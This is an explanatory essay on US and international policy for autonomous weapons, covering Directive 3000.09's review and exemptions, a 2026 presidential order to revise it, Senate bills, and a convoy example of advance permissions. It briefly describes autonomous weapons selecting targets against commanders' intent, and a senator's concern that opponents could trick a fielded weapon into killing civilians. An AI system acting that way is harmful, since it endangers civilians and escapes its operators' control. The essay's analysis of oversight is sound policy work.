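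Clause 1.2.c adds a senior review, in which two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. A substantial change in its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. Under clause 4.2, the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about such waivers.

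### The exemption for fast attacks

Clause 1.2.d(2) is where the argument from speed enters the rules. It exempts some defences from the senior review if they are meant to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, a weapon has to meet several conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages materiel, such as missiles or drones, and not people.
- It defends an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

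A separate clause exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

These defences are exempt only from the extra approval by senior officials. They must still allow appropriate human judgement and pass the tests. The exemption is narrower than the argument from speed, which would apply equally to a fast attack on enemy troops.

The glossary's supervision condition requires that an operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but not necessarily before the first shot. A gun that fires one burst before its crew can react might still count as supervised if the crew can prevent a second. Whether the first burst causes unacceptable damage depends on what is behind the target.

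Under clause 2.12.c, commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. For example, a unit would need the senior review before modifying its anti-drone gun to find and attack enemy soldiers by itself.

### A revision with a 90-day deadline

In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force. He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

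In Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it annually after that. The update must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and in ways that respect the chain of command. The memorandum accuses competitors of using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

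The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable but does not mention human judgement over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Correcting a system after it has fired could satisfy that definition.

Section 2(c) of the memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or change it without the government's approval. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons earlier in the year. A supplier could still argue for limits on the system's use before signing a contract, but it should have no means of enforcing them afterwards.

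No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revised text without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex. A law from December 2023 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to American policy.

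Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected a week after the order. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked whether anyone had analysed the risks of such a quick update (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He also warned that an opponent could try to trick a hastily fielded autonomous weapon into killing citizens of a country that hosts American forces, and that the host government might then withdraw the bases and overflight rights those forces depend on. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this possibility and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

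### What Congress has drafted

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in June 2026. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have banned the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. The ideas that advanced furthest came from two bills by Democrats, one from Chris Coons and Jack Reed and the other from Mark Kelly. The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee included much of both in its draft of the annual defence bill that month.

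According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. Weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft also bars autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Despite these limits, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

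Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), shows how hard it is to write such rules. Section 3 requires weapons that people can supervise and stop, but only "when appropriate given system design". That qualification is close to circular. If a company builds a missile without a radio, nobody can stop it after launch, and the company could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for that design. Without the qualification, the bill might rule out ordinary homing missiles that nobody can recall.

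Section 9 protects weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision, much like the exemption in the directive.

The most useful part of Kelly's bill may be its incident database. Units would have to report when a system selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". The database would therefore include errors that reviewers caught as well as those they missed. Nobody outside the Pentagon has such figures for the war in Iran. The bill also requires regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets by hand.

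Another section would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without supervision. The committee's draft gives the same office a central role in testing. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with more to test and far fewer staff.

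Congress had not passed a final defence bill by early December 2026, and none of the separate bills appears to have become law. A House subcommittee's draft included one section on updating the policy on autonomous systems and another on reporting AI incidents. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals left important gaps in the protection of civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

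The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to field these weapons faster. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October for starting initial operations. Congress needs to authorise the command, but the memo notes that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law is passed. The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers. The mission doesn't mention human judgement, which would still fall under the directive.

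### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's standard also varies. Since 2022, its Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its limits beforehand. Britain opposes weapons with no such involvement at any point in their life. In 2023, a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined. British policy and the American directive would probably allow much the same weapons, although Britain emphasizes human involvement more and has published less about how it approves weapons.

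In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China narrowly defined the weapons it would ban by five characteristics: they are lethal, have no human involvement at any point in their task, can't be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any army would want, and a drone that hunts tanks by itself would be legal as long as it had an off switch.

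Russia opposes a new treaty and argues that existing law is enough. It accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide how. It does not regard direct control by an operator as the only way.

All four governments can therefore endorse human control without agreeing on any weapon that they would give up.

### Why the UN talks have not produced a rule

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017 and works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. The group was due to settle the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, but there is still no treaty. Its drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the American and British wording and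 leaves open how much control is enough.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions don't bind states. In November 2025 one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for a resolution that urged progress towards negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it.

Supporters of a binding rule disagree about how much it should prohibit. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a ban. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and require that people be able to intervene.

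The two prohibitions would apply in full even in an emergency, however fast the opponent. But the proposal would not require a person to approve every shot, so a ship could still fire automatically at missiles.

### Writing the order beforehand

The limits on area, time and targets in the Red Cross proposal are a form of advance delegation. A small calculation shows why they matter. Suppose a gun fires automatically at anything that looks like an attacking drone, and some harmless aircraft match the description:

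harmless matches = matches per square kilometre per hour × area × hours

At an illustrative rate of 0.02 harmless matches per square kilometre per hour, a permission that covers a radius of 1 kilometre for two hours leads to an average of 0.13 harmless matches. With the same gun, a permission for 3 kilometres and 24 hours leads to nearly 14, because tripling the radius multiplies the area by nine and the longer period multiplies the exposure by another twelve. A tighter description of the target would reduce the rate.

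An order also has to specify what the machine does when it loses contact. A drone could return home, circle until the link recovers, complete an attack on a target its pilot had already chosen, or look for new targets. If a drone has more freedom to attack after losing contact, the enemy can trigger that mode by jamming the link, perhaps when civilians are nearby. It is usually safer to give an attacking drone less freedom when it loses contact.

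*Meaningful human command*, by the Australian researcher Kate Devitt, turns its comparison with patients' directives into a formal model. Before an operation, a commander would write a similar document, which Devitt calls an "advance control driver", while there is time to take legal advice, learn how the system behaves and consider what might go wrong. The system then acts within the document's terms when events move too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. On this view, a commander can exercise more control through a careful decision the day before than through a click made in ten seconds.

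The comparison with medicine has limits. Patients accept risks to themselves, while a commander accepts them on behalf of other people, who have no say. Patients' directives also often fail to cover what happens, and a relative or doctor then has to interpret them, but nobody can do this for a weapon that has lost its communications link. The document therefore needs a default for situations its author did not foresee, and for most weapons the obvious default is not to fire.

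### One convoy under five sets of conditions

For example, suppose such an order covers a supply convoy of twelve trucks that has to travel 60 kilometres. One truck carries a radar-guided gun for shooting down small drones, and a cable connects the gun to a crew in the cab. Two armed scout drones fly ahead, and a pilot at headquarters controls them by radio.

An FPV drone at 25 metres a second, detected 1,000 metres away, takes 30 seconds to come within 250 metres of the trucks. If the crew needs ten seconds to check each contact, they can check three in that time. If six arrive together, they need a minute. The commander might sign these instructions before the convoy leaves:

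| Conditions | Gun against drones | Armed scouts |
|---|---|---|
| Open road, no attack, good link | Crew approves each shot | Pilot approves each strike |
| Several drones attack, good link | Fires by itself at small aircraft within 1 km that are closing on the trucks, while the crew can stop it | Pilot approves each strike |
| Several drones attack, radio jammed | The same, for up to 30 minutes unless the officer with the convoy renews it | Fly to a meeting point and attack nothing |
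| Market town | Crew approves each shot, and the gun may not fire at low angles | Observe only |
| Two hours after departure | Returns to crew approval | Return to base |

The degree of human involvement changes with the threat and the link, but the commander chose each change in advance. The rules in the jammed row differ for the two weapons because the gun's crew can still see its targets and stop it through the cable, while the pilot can't see anything through the scouts' cameras.

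The rules would also apply differently to the gun and the scouts. The gun probably falls under the directive's exemption, since it is a supervised defence of crewed vehicles against drones. The scouts would need the senior review if they could choose their own targets after losing the link, and the Red Cross rule would forbid them if those targets were people. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, similarly thinks autonomous weapons may work in open sky or at sea, but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

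The table does not settle the hardest case, an attack by six drones while the convoy is in the market town. Some drones will probably get through if the crew approves each shot, but stray rounds may hit people in the town if the gun fires by itself. The commander can send the convoy around the town, accept the risk to the trucks, or allow automatic fire at high angles only. Having to write the order forces the commander to choose among these before the convoy leaves, when there is still time to change the route.

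### Does a flexible rule wear away under pressure?

Critics of flexible standards worry that armed forces will use each emergency to justify a little less control, until "appropriate" means whatever they are already doing. The Army's reversal on Patriot's automatic mode between 1984 and 1997 is some evidence for this.

The directive has become less restrictive. In its first version, from 2012, the exemption for defence against fast attacks covered only crewed installations and crewed platforms. The 2023 version added networked defences located elsewhere and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. It also dropped a sentence that forbade semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other uncrewed craft to select new targets after losing communications. That deletion may have little practical effect, because a weapon designed to do this would count as autonomous and need the senior review, but it made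 the limit less explicit.

Defenders of flexibility reply that a fixed rule would be unworkable, or that armed forces would evade it. Their case is strong if the rule requires a person to approve every shot. A ship's crew can't approve each burst of a gun that has five seconds to work. According to Hawley, the Air Force's permission rule of 2003 had already made Patriot useless against ballistic missiles. Such a rule is also easy to evade, because an officer who approves targets in bundles still obeys it.

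The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a useful test of whether a fixed rule can restrain armies, because such a mine explodes without a person deciding to set it off. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty restrained many armies for a quarter of a century. Then in 2025, with neighbouring Russia at war, several of the countries that felt most threatened decided to leave: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland.

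Those five governments had to withdraw publicly, though. They debated the decision, gave six months' notice and answered critics. An armed force under a flexible standard can loosen its practice by changing a setting or a manual, and outsiders may not learn of it for years. For example, the public can't tell whether the Pentagon has revised Directive 3000.09.

This suggests fixing the procedure and letting the degree of human control vary within it. A rule could require that every permission to act automatically has a named author and an expiry time, that only a person can renew it, and that the system records its actions. None of these requirements would slow down a gun during an attack. The rules could also ban a few uses outright where the need for speed is little justification, such as letting a machine select people as targets, which isn't necessary for intercepting missiles.

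Armed forces could evade this too, by renewing a two-hour permission twelve times a day without thinking about it. But an inspector could see that pattern in the log, whereas a permanent automatic setting would produce no renewals to count.

### Who is accountable for a decision made in advance?

Suppose the convoy's gun, firing automatically, shoots at a harmless survey drone and a stray round kills a farmer. The commander signed the permission that morning and never saw the drone. The crew were watching but had four seconds to react. The engineers wrote the recognition software years earlier, and senior officials approved the gun for use.

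Clause 1.2.b of the directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The statement quoted by NOTUS places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Under the heading "Accountability", section 2(d) of the president's memorandum holds commanders responsible mainly for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but doesn't mention wrongful strikes.

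This can be difficult to turn into a penalty. War-crimes law generally requires that someone intended the harm or knowingly took an unjustified risk. If the commander set sensible limits, the crew paid attention and the software failed in a way nobody had foreseen, there may be no crime. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The state is still answerable for what its forces do and can investigate and pay compensation, and armies can discipline officers for carelessness that falls short of a crime. The gap isn't unique to machines. No software was involved in the mistaken order in Afghanistan, and every report had supported it, but Ramos immediately took responsibility.

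Armies may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. The crew with four seconds to stop the gun risk being blamed this way, because their supervision makes the weapon acceptable on paper.

A fairer approach is to hold people responsible for what they could know and change when they decided. The commander should answer for the forecast behind the permission, including whether anyone checked for civilian drones along the route. The crew should answer for warnings they had time to act on. The officials who approved the gun should answer for whether its tests included harmless drones. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, similarly consider more than the moment of firing, including limits built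 into the design and oversight throughout a system's life.

This only works if investigators can find out who made each decision. Kelly's bill would require records of the target data, the system's logic and the operator's actions. The record should also include the permission, who gave it, its limits and each renewal. In the Patriot shootdown of 2 April 2003, a signed permission that expired every two hours would have shown who had chosen the automatic mode. It would also have reminded the officer who ordered the launchers to ready that it was still in force.
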